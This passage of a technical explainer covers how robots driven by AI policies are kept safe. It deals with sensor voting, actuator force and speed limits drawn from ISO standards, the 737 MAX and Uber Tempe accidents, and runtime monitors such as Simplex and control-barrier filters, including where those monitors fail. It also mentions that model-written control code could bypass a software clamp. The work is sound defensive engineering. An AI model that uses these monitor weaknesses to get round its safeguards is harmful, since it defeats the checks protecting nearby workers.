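Comparing sensors requires at least two, but the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim system relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If the example arm's camera puts the worker at 2 m and its lidar puts them at 5 m, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The arm can still act on the shorter distance, which is the cautious choice. For many quantities, neither reading is safer to act on. If two sensors disagree about whether a legged robot is leaning left or right, correcting in either direction could make it fall.

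With more sensors, the robot can use a majority vote. If up to f sensors may give arbitrary false readings, even ones that an attacker has coordinated, a majority will still be right as long as there are at least 2f + 1 sensors. Three sensors can therefore tolerate one false reading, and five can tolerate two. The sensors must all measure the same quantity at the same time, and the component that counts the votes must work correctly.

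For distances, the vote usually takes the median, the middle value when the readings are in order. If three sensors read 2.00, 2.02 and 5.00 m, the median is 2.02 m, but the one false reading raises the average by a metre, to 3.01 m. With 2f + 1 readings, of which at most f are false, f readings lie on each side of the median. If the median itself is false, at most f − 1 other readings are false, so each side must include a true one. The median therefore always lies within the range of the true readings. With only 2f sensors, f readings could be true and f false, and a vote could not determine which group was right.

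Cameras that watch the same area may not measure the same quantity. Suppose three cameras watch the handover zone from different angles, and the robot's arm hides the worker's hand from two of them. All three images are accurate, but a majority vote would classify the zone as empty. It is safer to treat the zone as occupied if any camera shows someone there.

### Shared causes and the dirty window

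Suppose each of three sensors is wrong with probability 0.01, and the errors are independent. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01³. Together these come to about 0.0003, so voting makes an error more than 30 times less likely. (This counts two wrong sensors as a wrong majority even if their errors point in opposite directions.)

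If a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects all three at once, the shared failures have probability 0.001, and each sensor fails on its own with probability 0.009. Independent failures then produce a wrong majority about 0.00024 of the time. Adding the shared failures raises this to about 0.0012, four times the earlier figure. Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several components meant to back each other up.

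| Share of failures with a common cause | Wrong majority, three sensors | Wrong majority, five sensors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10% | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| 30% | 0.0031 | 0.0030 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Once a tenth of failures are shared, adding two more sensors of the same kind helps very little. The share is also hard to know in advance. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a scoring method for digital control systems in which this share, called the beta factor, ranges from 0.001 for the best design to 0.3 for the worst.

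Three cameras behind one dirty window are the extreme case of sensors failing together. If dirt hides a worker 1% of the time, it hides the worker from all three cameras at once, so a vote among them is wrong 1% of the time, just as a single camera would be. Better cameras wouldn't help, and their perfect agreement would make the false result look more trustworthy.

Sensors that fail together can give wrong readings that look plausible, as in a 2008 Airbus A320 accident near Perpignan, France. Angle-of-attack sensors measure the angle at which air meets an aircraft. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding these sensors, and water entered at least two of the three and later froze. Code7700, citing the official investigation, reports that the two sensors stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°, values consistent with cruising flight. The crew didn't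 notice. When they slowed the aircraft for a low-speed test, the protection against stalling did not work, and they lost control.

Both frozen readings were in range, neither had jumped, and they differed by only 0.4°, so a majority vote would have rejected the one working sensor. A residual test based on speed could have detected the fault, because an aircraft in level flight needs a larger angle of attack as it slows down.

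Using different kinds of sensor reduces the shared fraction. ISO 13849-1 includes a points system for measures against common causes. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* list 15 points for separating signal paths and 20 for using different technologies or physical principles. For the example arm, a pressure-sensitive floor mat would still detect the worker when the window was dirty, but a lidar behind the same window might not. Diversity never removes common causes completely, and the mat could still share a power supply or a computer with the cameras.

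### The cost of false alarms

Cross-checks can stop the robot when nothing is wrong, and critics can object that people will eventually switch them off. If the residuals follow a normal distribution and k is 3, a healthy sensor exceeds the limit in 0.27% of checks, which is about 97 false alarms an hour at 10 checks a second.

Requiring three alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about one in 1,400 hours if the errors were independent. The improvement would be smaller in practice because errors often last. For example, glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. Waiting for three alarms would also delay the response by 0.2 s, during which the arm's hand can travel 20 cm.

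Aircraft designers make the same trade-off with much longer delays. The 737-800 warns its pilots when two angle-of-attack readings differ by more than 10° for at least 10 s, according to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. A limit that wide can miss real faults. AeroInside's *Transavia France B738 at Paris on Feb 8th 2018* reports that investigators found a damaged sensor after an incident in 2018, and that its error had probably been too small to trigger the warning before the previous day's flight.

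A badly chosen check can make a robot useless. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that halted the arm whenever its images were old or repeated. The rule did no harm in normal operation, but when every image was three frames late, it reduced success from 76% to zero. Their full safeguard, which estimated the delay, adjusted the images and checked the resulting actions, raised success with late images to 86%. Success in normal operation was essentially unchanged, at 94% with the safeguard and 93% without it. False alarms are therefore a better reason to design cross-checks carefully than to omit them.

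The robot can also slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarm persists. At 0.25 m/s, the hand would travel 5 cm during the 0.2 s needed for confirmation, instead of 20 cm at its original speed. This makes waiting for confirmation less risky, and a false alarm causes a brief delay instead of a full stop.

Some newer detectors check the policy itself for signs of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far the model's internal signals are from those in its training data, and whether successive plans for the same movement conflict. It needs no examples of failure. *CalVLA* (2026) trains the policy so that its confidence better separates success from failure, but average task success fell. Engineers often set the alarm thresholds of such detectors using sample runs, and the false-alarm rate holds only in similar conditions. A threshold set with a clean lens may produce far more alarms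 once dust has built up.

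## Actuator limits and what they guarantee

Sensor checks take time and miss some faults, and the arm keeps moving in the meantime. An actuator limit bounds force, torque, speed, travel or energy regardless of what the policy commands, so it can protect the worker even when the fault goes undetected. How much it protects the worker depends on where it sits in the machine and which quantity it bounds.

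### Where a limit can sit

A motor too weak to injure anyone is the hardest limit to defeat. Gearing matters as much as motor size, because a gearbox that halves a joint's speed roughly doubles its force. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, puts weak machines in Class I. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists the limits for this class as a moving mass of 10 kg, a top speed of 0.25 m/s and a maximum force of 50 N. The hardware itself must be unable to exceed these limits, without help from safety functions. The example arm is too fast, and the mass of its moving base would count as well, so it belongs in Class II with most other robots. Even a weak motor stops being a safeguard if a technician replaces it with a stronger one or if a raised arm falls under its own weight.

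A slipping clutch sits between the motor and the joint and gives way above a set torque. It works even if the electronics fail completely. But it can seize with rust, or someone can overtighten it because it keeps slipping during heavy work. It also can't remove the momentum of the parts beyond it. An end stop is a solid block that the joint can't turn past. The energy it must absorb grows with the square of the speed. A stop built for 5 J, the energy of the 10 kg arm at 1 m/s, would face 20 J at 2 m/s and might break. An end stop also doesn't protect a worker standing inside the arm's permitted range.

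The motor drive can limit torque by limiting current, because an electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current. The resulting limit on force depends on where the arm makes contact. A shoulder joint limited to 60 newton-metres can push with up to 75 N at a point 0.8 m away, but with up to 300 N at a point 0.2 m away, where it could catch the worker's elbow. When the arm is almost straight, modest joint torques can also produce a very large force along its length. A current sensor that reads too low would defeat the limit, because the drive would supply more current than it measured.

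Safety-rated monitoring measures speed or torque with electronics built to a stated performance level. A reading above the limit triggers a protective stop, which the machine starts itself. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, every industrial robot application must have a reduced-speed function that keeps it to 0.25 m/s or less, by default at performance level d. With monitoring, the robot can briefly exceed the limit before braking starts. Suppose a fault makes the motors push the example arm's hand forward with 100 N while it is already moving at a 1 m/s limit. If braking starts 0.1 s later, the 10 kg arm will have gained another 1 m/s and reached twice the limit. Monitoring also fails if someone enters the wrong limit, or if it uses the same broken sensor as motor control.

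A clamp in ordinary software is the easiest limit to defeat. It may be a single line of code that replaces any commanded speed above 1 m/s with 1 m/s. Such a clamp is easy to add and catches many bad commands, but small programming errors can disable it. If a programmer sets the limit to 1,000, thinking that speeds are in millimetres per second, a command of 5 m/s passes. Some invalid calculations produce a value called "not a number". Every greater-than comparison with that value is false, so a clamp that acts only when the speed is greater than 1 lets it through. Another program may also bypass the clamp by sending commands straight to the motor drive. A language model that writes its own control code could do this by accident.

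ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) allows several of these approaches, with separate clauses on mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based limits to a robot's motion. A sensible design combines them, using a software clamp for everyday errors and a physical limit in case the software or the drive fails.

### How fast the arm may hit someone

Designers of robots that work beside people usually choose a speed that keeps the force of a collision below a pain threshold. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, provides the thresholds and a formula for the speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the formula from a model in which the robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H that is at rest but free to recoil, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k.

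1. The flesh is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. Because the total momentum hasn't changed, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
2. By then, the two masses together have lost ½μv² of kinetic energy, where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass.
3. The spring has stored this energy. A spring that pushes with force F stores F² / (2k).

Setting the two energies equal, with F as the permitted force, gives the highest permitted contact speed:

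v = F / √(μk)

The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. It is 0.57 kg when the 10 kg arm hits a 0.6 kg hand, and 8 kg when it hits a 40 kg chest. The table applies the formula to the example arm, using the ISO/TS 15066 constants reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The permitted force in a blow is twice the permitted sustained force, except for the head, where the two are equal.

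| Body part | Permitted force in a blow | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest contact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.24 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Lower leg | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.36 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s |

At 1 m/s, the example arm's impact is within limits for the worker's hand but not for the chest. The hand is light and recoils quickly, so the force peaks at 206 N. The heavy chest hardly moves, so the force reaches 447 N, above the 280 N limit.

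If the arm might hit any part of the body, it must keep to the limit for the face, so carrying a wrench one metre would take about 7 s. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a typical arm could move more than ten times faster if it could tell which body part it might hit and whether that part could recoil. But that information would come from cameras and perception software, and the limit is supposed to protect people from their errors. A limit that depends on the worker's distance has the same weakness.

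The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the robot and the body part. If the worker reaches toward the arm at 1 m/s while the arm approaches at 1 m/s, the force on the hand is 412 N. The robot can limit only its own speed, so it would have to slow to 0.36 m/s to allow for such a reach.

Braking after contact comes too late to reduce the peak force. In this model, the force peaks about 4 ms after first touch for a hand and 28 ms for a chest, but the arm takes 100 ms to react. The arm must therefore be moving slowly enough before contact. Even a Class I robot might not be slow enough for the face. ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as its load plus half its moving mass, which is 5 kg for the heaviest Class I robot when it carries nothing. By the same formula, such a robot moving at 0.25 m/s would hit a face with 105 N, although it can push with only 50 N.

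### Blows and clamping

A blow from a robot, which ISO/TS 15066 calls "transient contact", is brief because the body part recoils. In clamping, or "quasi-static contact", the robot traps the body part against something fixed, such as a bench, and the motors can keep pressing. The specification limits this sustained force to 140 N on a hand.

A trapped hand can't recoil, so its mass in the model is infinite. This raises the reduced mass from 0.57 kg to the arm's full 10 kg and lowers the highest permitted speed to 0.16 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't make this correction. With the usual 0.6 kg for the hand, the 140 N limit would allow 0.68 m/s, more than four times as fast. Clamping also needs a separate limit on sustained force, because a slow arm with strong motors can still crush a hand.

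The specification is unclear about a short blow to a hand that can't recoil, such as when the arm hits a hand resting on the bench and immediately backs away. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested this case with four commercial robots and a measuring device in place of the hand. They set each robot's speed so that the formula, treating the hand as infinitely heavy, predicted 280 N. One robot, moving at only 0.28 m/s, hit the device with 427 N. The same robot at the same speed produced 292 N at a point 20 cm further out. For contact with the back, the formula mostly predicted more force than the robots produced, an overestimate that is safe but makes the robots slower than necessary.

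Kirschner and colleagues conclude that engineers should measure such forces instead of calculating them. ISO (2023) has since published test methods. Measurement is slow, however, and Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a safe speed for one position and one body part. They estimate more than five hours for three positions and two body parts. This is manageable for a robot that repeats one programmed motion. An AI policy can approach the worker from a new direction at every handover, so its engineers have to test the worst positions the arm can reach, or set a limit with a wide margin.

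### How good the contact limits are

ISO 10218-2:2025 (ISO, 2025) incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066 into the main standard for robot applications. Annex M contains the contact limits, unchanged from ISO/TS 15066, and Annex N covers how to validate an application against them. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance. Annex C, on how reliably safety functions must work, is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety beside people depends on the whole application, including the tool and the task. In the European Union, the standard has had legal weight since September 2026. IBF Solutions explains that a manufacturer that follows the standard can presume its machine meets the safety requirements the standard covers.

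The evidence for the limits is weaker than their precise values suggest. Zanella and colleagues trace them partly to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. The study didn't test blows, and the limits for blows are multiples of the sustained limits. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) are more critical. They write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that the existing limits and stiffness values rest on a literature survey and that no experiment on people had ever verified them.

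Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute where Behrens works then swung a pendulum at more than 100 volunteers in a series of studies. They arrived at impact limits of 250 N for the back of the hand and 360 N for the palm, compared with the existing 280 N. The limit for the breastbone was only 110 N, less than half the existing value for the chest. Using that force and keeping the other constants unchanged would reduce the example arm's highest permitted speed against the chest from 0.63 to 0.25 m/s. The researchers judged blows to the neck muscle too dangerous to test and estimated that limit from other data. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association that funded much of this research, standards committees will take the results into account in the next revision. Until then, a designer could reasonably use the lower value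 for the chest.

Limits set at the pain threshold are cautious, since pain usually begins before injury. But the pain measurements and ISO 10218-2 both concern working adults, and the standard assumes a workplace that the public can't freely enter. A household robot that meets these limits could still hurt a toddler or a frail person.

Force limits don't protect people from sharp tools, because injury then depends mainly on pressure, the force divided by the contact area. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that a Class I robot pushing with 50 N over half a square centimetre produces 100 N/cm², which is below the pain threshold everywhere the Mainz researchers tested. If the example arm holds a chisel with an edge 20 mm wide and 0.1 mm thick, the same 50 N produces 2,500 N/cm². To stay at 100 N/cm², the arm could push with only 2 N, about the weight of a 200 g chisel. Designers following ISO/TS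 15066, which covers only blunt contact, must avoid sharp contact in all cases. For the example arm, that means keeping a fixed cover over the blade or leaving chisels off the tool rack, since no practical speed limit makes contact with a bare edge safe.

### Bounded steps and unbounded totals

If each command can move the hand by at most d, N commands can move it by up to N × d, so limiting each command doesn't limit the total distance. A clamp that allows 10 cm per decision lets the example arm travel a metre in a second, for example if a frozen camera image makes the policy repeat the same forward movement. Limiting force doesn't limit speed either. If friction is small, a steady 50 N push accelerates the 10 kg arm from rest to 2 m/s in 0.4 s, over a distance of 40 cm.

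On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic command that was limited in size became dangerous when it was repeated. Boeing added a system called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing's *What does MCAS do?* lists three conditions for activation: the pilot was flying manually, the wing flaps were up, and the nose was at an unusually high angle to the oncoming air.

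Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by 0.6° in ten seconds and to use accelerometers as well as angle-of-attack sensors. AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development* reports that a later version could move it by 2.5° in the same time and relied mainly on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The redesign therefore removed a check on the system's input while increasing its power.

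Each activation still had a limit of 2.5°. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column. But MCAS started again if the sensor still indicated a high angle five seconds after the pilots used the switches, according to *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*, a summary of the US investigators' findings. The new activation could move the stabiliser another 2.5°. If MCAS moved the stabiliser by 2.5° each time and the pilots moved it back by only 1.5°, five activations would leave it 5° out of position, although none had exceeded its limit. The aviation blog Satcom Guru (2018) estimated from unofficial information that, with no resistance from the pilots, the stabiliser could reach its nose-down limit in about 55 seconds from one assumed starting position.

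Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). A faulty angle-of-attack reading had repeatedly triggered MCAS, which moved the stabiliser in bursts, and the pilots kept countering it. These bursts didn't look like the continuous runaway movement that pilots train to recognise.

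On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off. The left angle-of-attack reading had become wrong ten seconds after the nose lifted from the runway, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Eventually the crew could no longer overcome the nose-down movement. This crash and the earlier crash of Lion Air Flight 610 killed 346 people in total.

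The Seattle Times' *The inside story of MCAS* reports that Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within three seconds. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous". Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) objects that repeated activation in effect gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited power over the stabiliser.

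In its review, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), treated reliance on a single sensor, repeated commands after a reset and the amount of stabiliser movement as three separate safety issues, and Boeing addressed each one. Boeing's *737 MAX Software Updates* explains that the system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS stays off if they disagree by 5.5° or more with the flaps up. MCAS also activates only once per high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome its total effect by pulling back on the control column. The last two changes help even if the sensor comparison fails, because they limit total stabiliser movement and not just each step.

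Robot engineers use a similar limit called a virtual energy tank. Zanella and colleagues describe a controller that starts with a fixed amount of energy, uses some of it with each push on the arm, and can't push any further once the energy runs out. A chest can absorb about 1.6 J before the force exceeds the limit for a blow. Starting from rest, a 1.6 J tank would keep the example arm below 0.56 m/s. But lifting a 1 kg hammer by 20 cm takes 2 J, so a useful arm needs its tank refilled, and each refill is a new allowance, much like another MCAS activation. A tank large enough to avoid refills would give almost no protection.

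### When the actuator itself fails

Most of these limits depend on the actuator following its commands, stopping when it should and holding what it carries. Feng and colleagues list heat, wear, backlash and random hardware faults among the problems that can degrade a robot's control without any attack. Such problems can make a correctly chosen limit ineffective.

A stuck joint sensor can cause a runaway drive. If the sensor sticks at 30° when the policy commands 35°, the controller keeps applying torque to close a 5° gap that never appears to shrink. The command is within every software limit, and a speed monitor that uses the same sensor calculates a speed of zero. A second sensor can expose the fault, and a clutch or end stop still works, but halting the motor requires a way to cut its power.

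Valves control the flow that moves hydraulic and pneumatic machines. Dirt can jam a valve open, so that the machine keeps moving after the controller has commanded the valve to close. In a laboratory where a chatbot controls the pumps, the same fault can let through more liquid than a limit of 10 ml per command allows. A second valve in the same line can stop the flow, and a relief valve can limit the pressure.

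The example arm's brake normally stops the hand from 1 m/s in 0.2 s, over 10 cm. If wear halves the braking force, the hand needs 0.4 s and 20 cm. A speed limit based on the original braking distance is then too high, even if the speed monitor works perfectly. Regular brake tests are the obvious way to detect this, because the wear may not show in normal motion.

Worn gears have free play between their teeth, called backlash. Half a degree of play at the shoulder lets a hand 0.8 m away move 7 mm without the motor turning. A position sensor on the motor can't detect this movement, so the hand can pass a software limit by several millimetres. This rarely matters in open space, but it does where the limit is supposed to leave just enough room for a finger.

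A hot motor produces less torque from the same current because its magnets weaken, and many drives also reduce the current to protect the windings. The upper limit on torque still holds, but an overheated motor may not supply the minimum torque a robot arm needs to slow down or hold up a heavy tool.

**Dropped load.** If the arm drops a 1 kg hammer from a height of one metre, the hammer lands with about 10 J of energy, twice that of the example arm at full speed. Limits on the arm's motors have no effect once the hammer has left the gripper. A low limit on grip force protects the worker's fingers but makes a drop more likely. A spring-closed gripper will hold on to the hammer if the power fails, but it will also hold on to a trapped finger.

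## Checks between decision and motion

An actuator limit applies whatever the situation. If the example arm must never hit a face with painful force, it has to stay at or below 0.14 m/s even when nobody is in the room. A gate is a check between decision and motion that can block or change a proposed action, and it can take the situation into account. It could allow 1 m/s while the worker is across the room and slow the arm as they approach. But a gate relies on information about the surroundings, which may be wrong. Gates range from a single switch to a program that checks evidence from the AI.

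### Fixed interlocks

A fixed interlock allows an action only while a simple condition holds, much as a microwave oven runs only while its door is shut. Suppose a pressure-sensitive mat covers the floor around the example arm.

1. The policy proposes moving the hand at 1 m/s.
2. The interlock reads one signal, which shows whether anyone is standing on the mat.
3. If the mat is empty, the command goes to the motion controller unchanged.
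4. If someone is on the mat, the interlock reduces the speed to 0.14 m/s.

The interlock does not process images and has only two states, so engineers can test it completely. But it is crude. The worker has to stand on the mat to take a tool, so the arm moves very slowly throughout every handover, even when its hand is moving away from the worker.

Interlocks also suit AI agents that control equipment by calling tools. In *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*, Rüb and Gerhards (2026) propose a hard-coded, AI-free layer that validates every action before a device carries it out. It would stop an agent from overheating a boiler or moving a robot arm outside safe limits. They analyse the design but do not test it. A rule that caps the boiler's temperature setting works however the agent arrived at its command, but it covers only the hazards the engineer thought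 of. If an agent kept the setting within the cap but closed the valve that lets heat leave the boiler, the interlock would allow both commands unless it had a rule about the combination.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, has two controllers. An advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a learned policy, normally runs the machine. A simpler controller that engineers have verified stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives another example, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

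The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the simple controller could take over and keep the machine safe from then on. Suppose the example arm's simple controller just brakes. From 1 m/s, the hand travels 10 cm while the system reacts and another 10 cm while it brakes. If the hand is 15 cm from a stationary worker and approaching at 1 m/s, the state is admissible because the hand has touched nobody. But the state is no longer recoverable, because the hand needs 20 cm to stop.

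At each step, the system therefore does the following:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out whether the arm is sure to be in a recoverable state at the next check.
3. If it is, the action goes ahead.
4. If it isn't, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

Designers often carry out the second step by adding a margin for the largest possible change between checks. If the module checks ten times a second, the hand can travel 10 cm between checks, so the simple controller has to take over at 30 cm. With 1,000 checks a second, the margin is 1 mm, and the policy can keep control until the hand is 20.1 cm away.

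Handing control back is also risky. If the policy regained control as soon as the arm slowed, it might speed the arm toward the worker again, and the arm would jerk as control switched back and forth. Such switching can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents this with a dwell time, a minimum period during which the simple controller must keep control.

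The arm's recoverable states can be described by a short formula, but those of a walking robot or an aircraft can be very hard to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that fast switching rules are only as reliable as the calculations behind them, and that restrictive calculations make the rules overcautious. Simplex also has to work when the policy's software crashes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that the simple controller and decision module must run correctly.

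### Control barrier functions

Simplex either leaves the policy in charge or replaces it. A control barrier function instead lets a filter change each command as little as safety allows. The function, h, is positive in safe states, zero at their edge and negative outside them. For the example arm and a stationary person, it can be

h = d − 0.1v − v²/10

where d is the distance between hand and person in metres, and v is the hand's speed toward the person in metres per second. The term 0.1v is the distance the hand travels during the 0.1 s reaction time. The last term is the braking distance. Stopping from 1 m/s in 0.2 s requires a deceleration of 5 m/s², and the braking distance at that rate is v²/(2 × 5). The hand can stop in time if h is at least zero, which means

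d ≥ 0.1v + v²/10

At a distance of 10 cm, this simplifies to v² + v ≤ 1, so the hand may move no faster than about 0.62 m/s.

The filter also limits how quickly the arm can use up its remaining margin. The barrier condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, the arm may approach quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate shrinks too, and when h reaches zero it may not fall any further. An arm that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one. If α is 10 per second and the hand approaches at a steady 1 m/s, h falls by 1 m every second. The condition allows this until h is 0.1 m, when the hand is 30 cm away. From there, the filter slows the hand gradually.

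At every control step, the filter searches for the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the condition. If the policy's command already satisfies it, the filter passes the command on unchanged. If the policy commands a diagonal movement that approaches the person too fast, the filter reduces the movement toward the person and can leave the sideways movement unchanged.

A barrier filter's gentler correction can preserve more of the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compared a barrier filter with a switching filter on a robot handling a bag whose contents could spill. Both prevented spills, but the barrier filter interfered less with the task, and the robot completed it successfully more often. The barrier function here was a learned model, because nobody has a simple formula for when a bag will spill.

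The formula for the arm assumes the person stands still. A person reaching toward the arm at 1 m/s covers extra distance during the 0.1 + v/5 seconds the arm takes to react and brake. The table gives the highest safe speed in each case for an arm limited to 1 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Person standing still | Person reaching toward the arm at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.37 m/s | 0 |
| 10 cm | 0.62 m/s | 0 |
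| 20 cm | 1 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 30 cm | 1 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| 50 cm | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |

The guarantee also requires accurate knowledge of the arm, including how worn its brakes are. The distance must be current, not taken from an old camera image, and measured from the nearest part of the machine, which may be an elbow or the end of a wrench.

### A barrier filter on a vision-language-action model

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a camera-based barrier filter to the VLA π0.5 without retraining the model. A vision-language model first names an object for the robot to avoid, such as a glass. A detector then finds the object in the camera images, and depth measurements are used to fit an ellipsoid around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter adjusts each command to keep these five away from the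 object's ellipsoid, which follows the object as it moves. The calculation takes about 2 ms, which easily fits within the 50 ms between commands.

The table shows average results from simulated tests under six conditions, five of them with a moving object. A collision means the object shifted by more than a millimetre, even without direct contact.

| Result | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
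| Collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Robot touched the object | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The filter more than halved collisions, and task success fell by only 1.5 percentage points. That fall was not statistically significant, but the test couldn't rule out a loss of more than three points. A real robot arm touched the object in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it, though 16 attempts are too few to measure the effect on task success precisely.

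With a collision rate of 27%, the filter is still far from guaranteeing that the arm avoids collisions. Perception errors explain only part of that rate. In the condition where the object moved furthest, the collision rate was 22.4% with camera-based tracking and 18.4% when the filter received the object's exact shape and motion. The filter also applies each command for a short period, approximates how the arm's joints will move and leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded. In 6 of 624 attempts, it protected the wrong object because the vision-language model's description led the detector to it.

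The most important weakness is that when the filter finds no command that satisfies the condition, Agarwal's software carries out the policy's original command. The filter therefore gives no protection when the danger may be greatest. For an arm beside a person, braking would usually be a better default. Agarwal lists safe fallback behaviour as future work and presents the fall in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

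Other filters also depend on perception. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that learned filters preserved more task success when given exact obstacle positions than when they had to infer them from images. Avoiding contact also conflicts with doing useful work. *ProbeAct* (2026) creates safety zones only around places where a robot has repeatedly failed, because a permanent zone for every small error would restrict the robot too much. It switches the filter off while the robot grasps and carries an object. This suits zones meant to prevent repeated mistakes, but a filter that protects the worker would have to stay on during the handover, when their hand is closest.

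### Why a conventional monitor falls short

In Simplex, perception software outside the gate usually supplies the positions of people and obstacles. That software is then part of the trusted base. Jackson and colleagues considered giving the gate its own, simpler perception instead, but concluded that this would not work for self-driving cars. They want a monitor, their term for such a gate, to have three properties:

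- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous.
- **Sensitive:** it keeps the vehicle safe across a wide range of typical conditions, rather than just making some collisions less severe.

A monitor that never lets the car move and one that never intervenes can both be verified, but the first is not tolerant, because it stops the car in harmless scenes, and the second is not sensitive, because it does not respond to real dangers. A monitor that is both tolerant and sensitive must distinguish real dangers from harmless scenes, and Jackson and colleagues argue that the software needed for this is too complex to verify.

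Falling snow reflects some of a lidar's laser pulses, so a simple monitor that brakes for every nearby reflection would keep stopping the vehicle on an empty road. If the monitor brakes only when at least 10% of the lidar points are close, it can miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. A program that recognises snowflakes could solve the problem, but engineers would then have to verify that program too.

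Existing systems make different compromises. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple and rarely intervenes without cause, but it may brake too late to prevent a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for automated cars, can avoid needless interventions and still catch dangerous situations, but it depends on the car's full perception system, which nobody can realistically verify.

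The argument is persuasive for open roads, but it doesn't prove that no such monitor can exist. It depends on how hard the scene is to interpret, and engineers can sometimes simplify it. A factory robot behind a fence needs only a door switch, because nobody should be inside while it runs. The conflict returns when a robot works beside people. The example arm's gate has to let the hand approach a worker who is reaching for a wrench, but stop it from striking one who is looking away.

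### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The official report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed what the car's software did as it approached her at about 71 km/h.

| Time before impact | What the automated driving system did |
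|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Her classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the system predicted no collision |
| 1.5 s | The system placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 s | Suppression ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
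| 0.02 s | The human operator began to steer |

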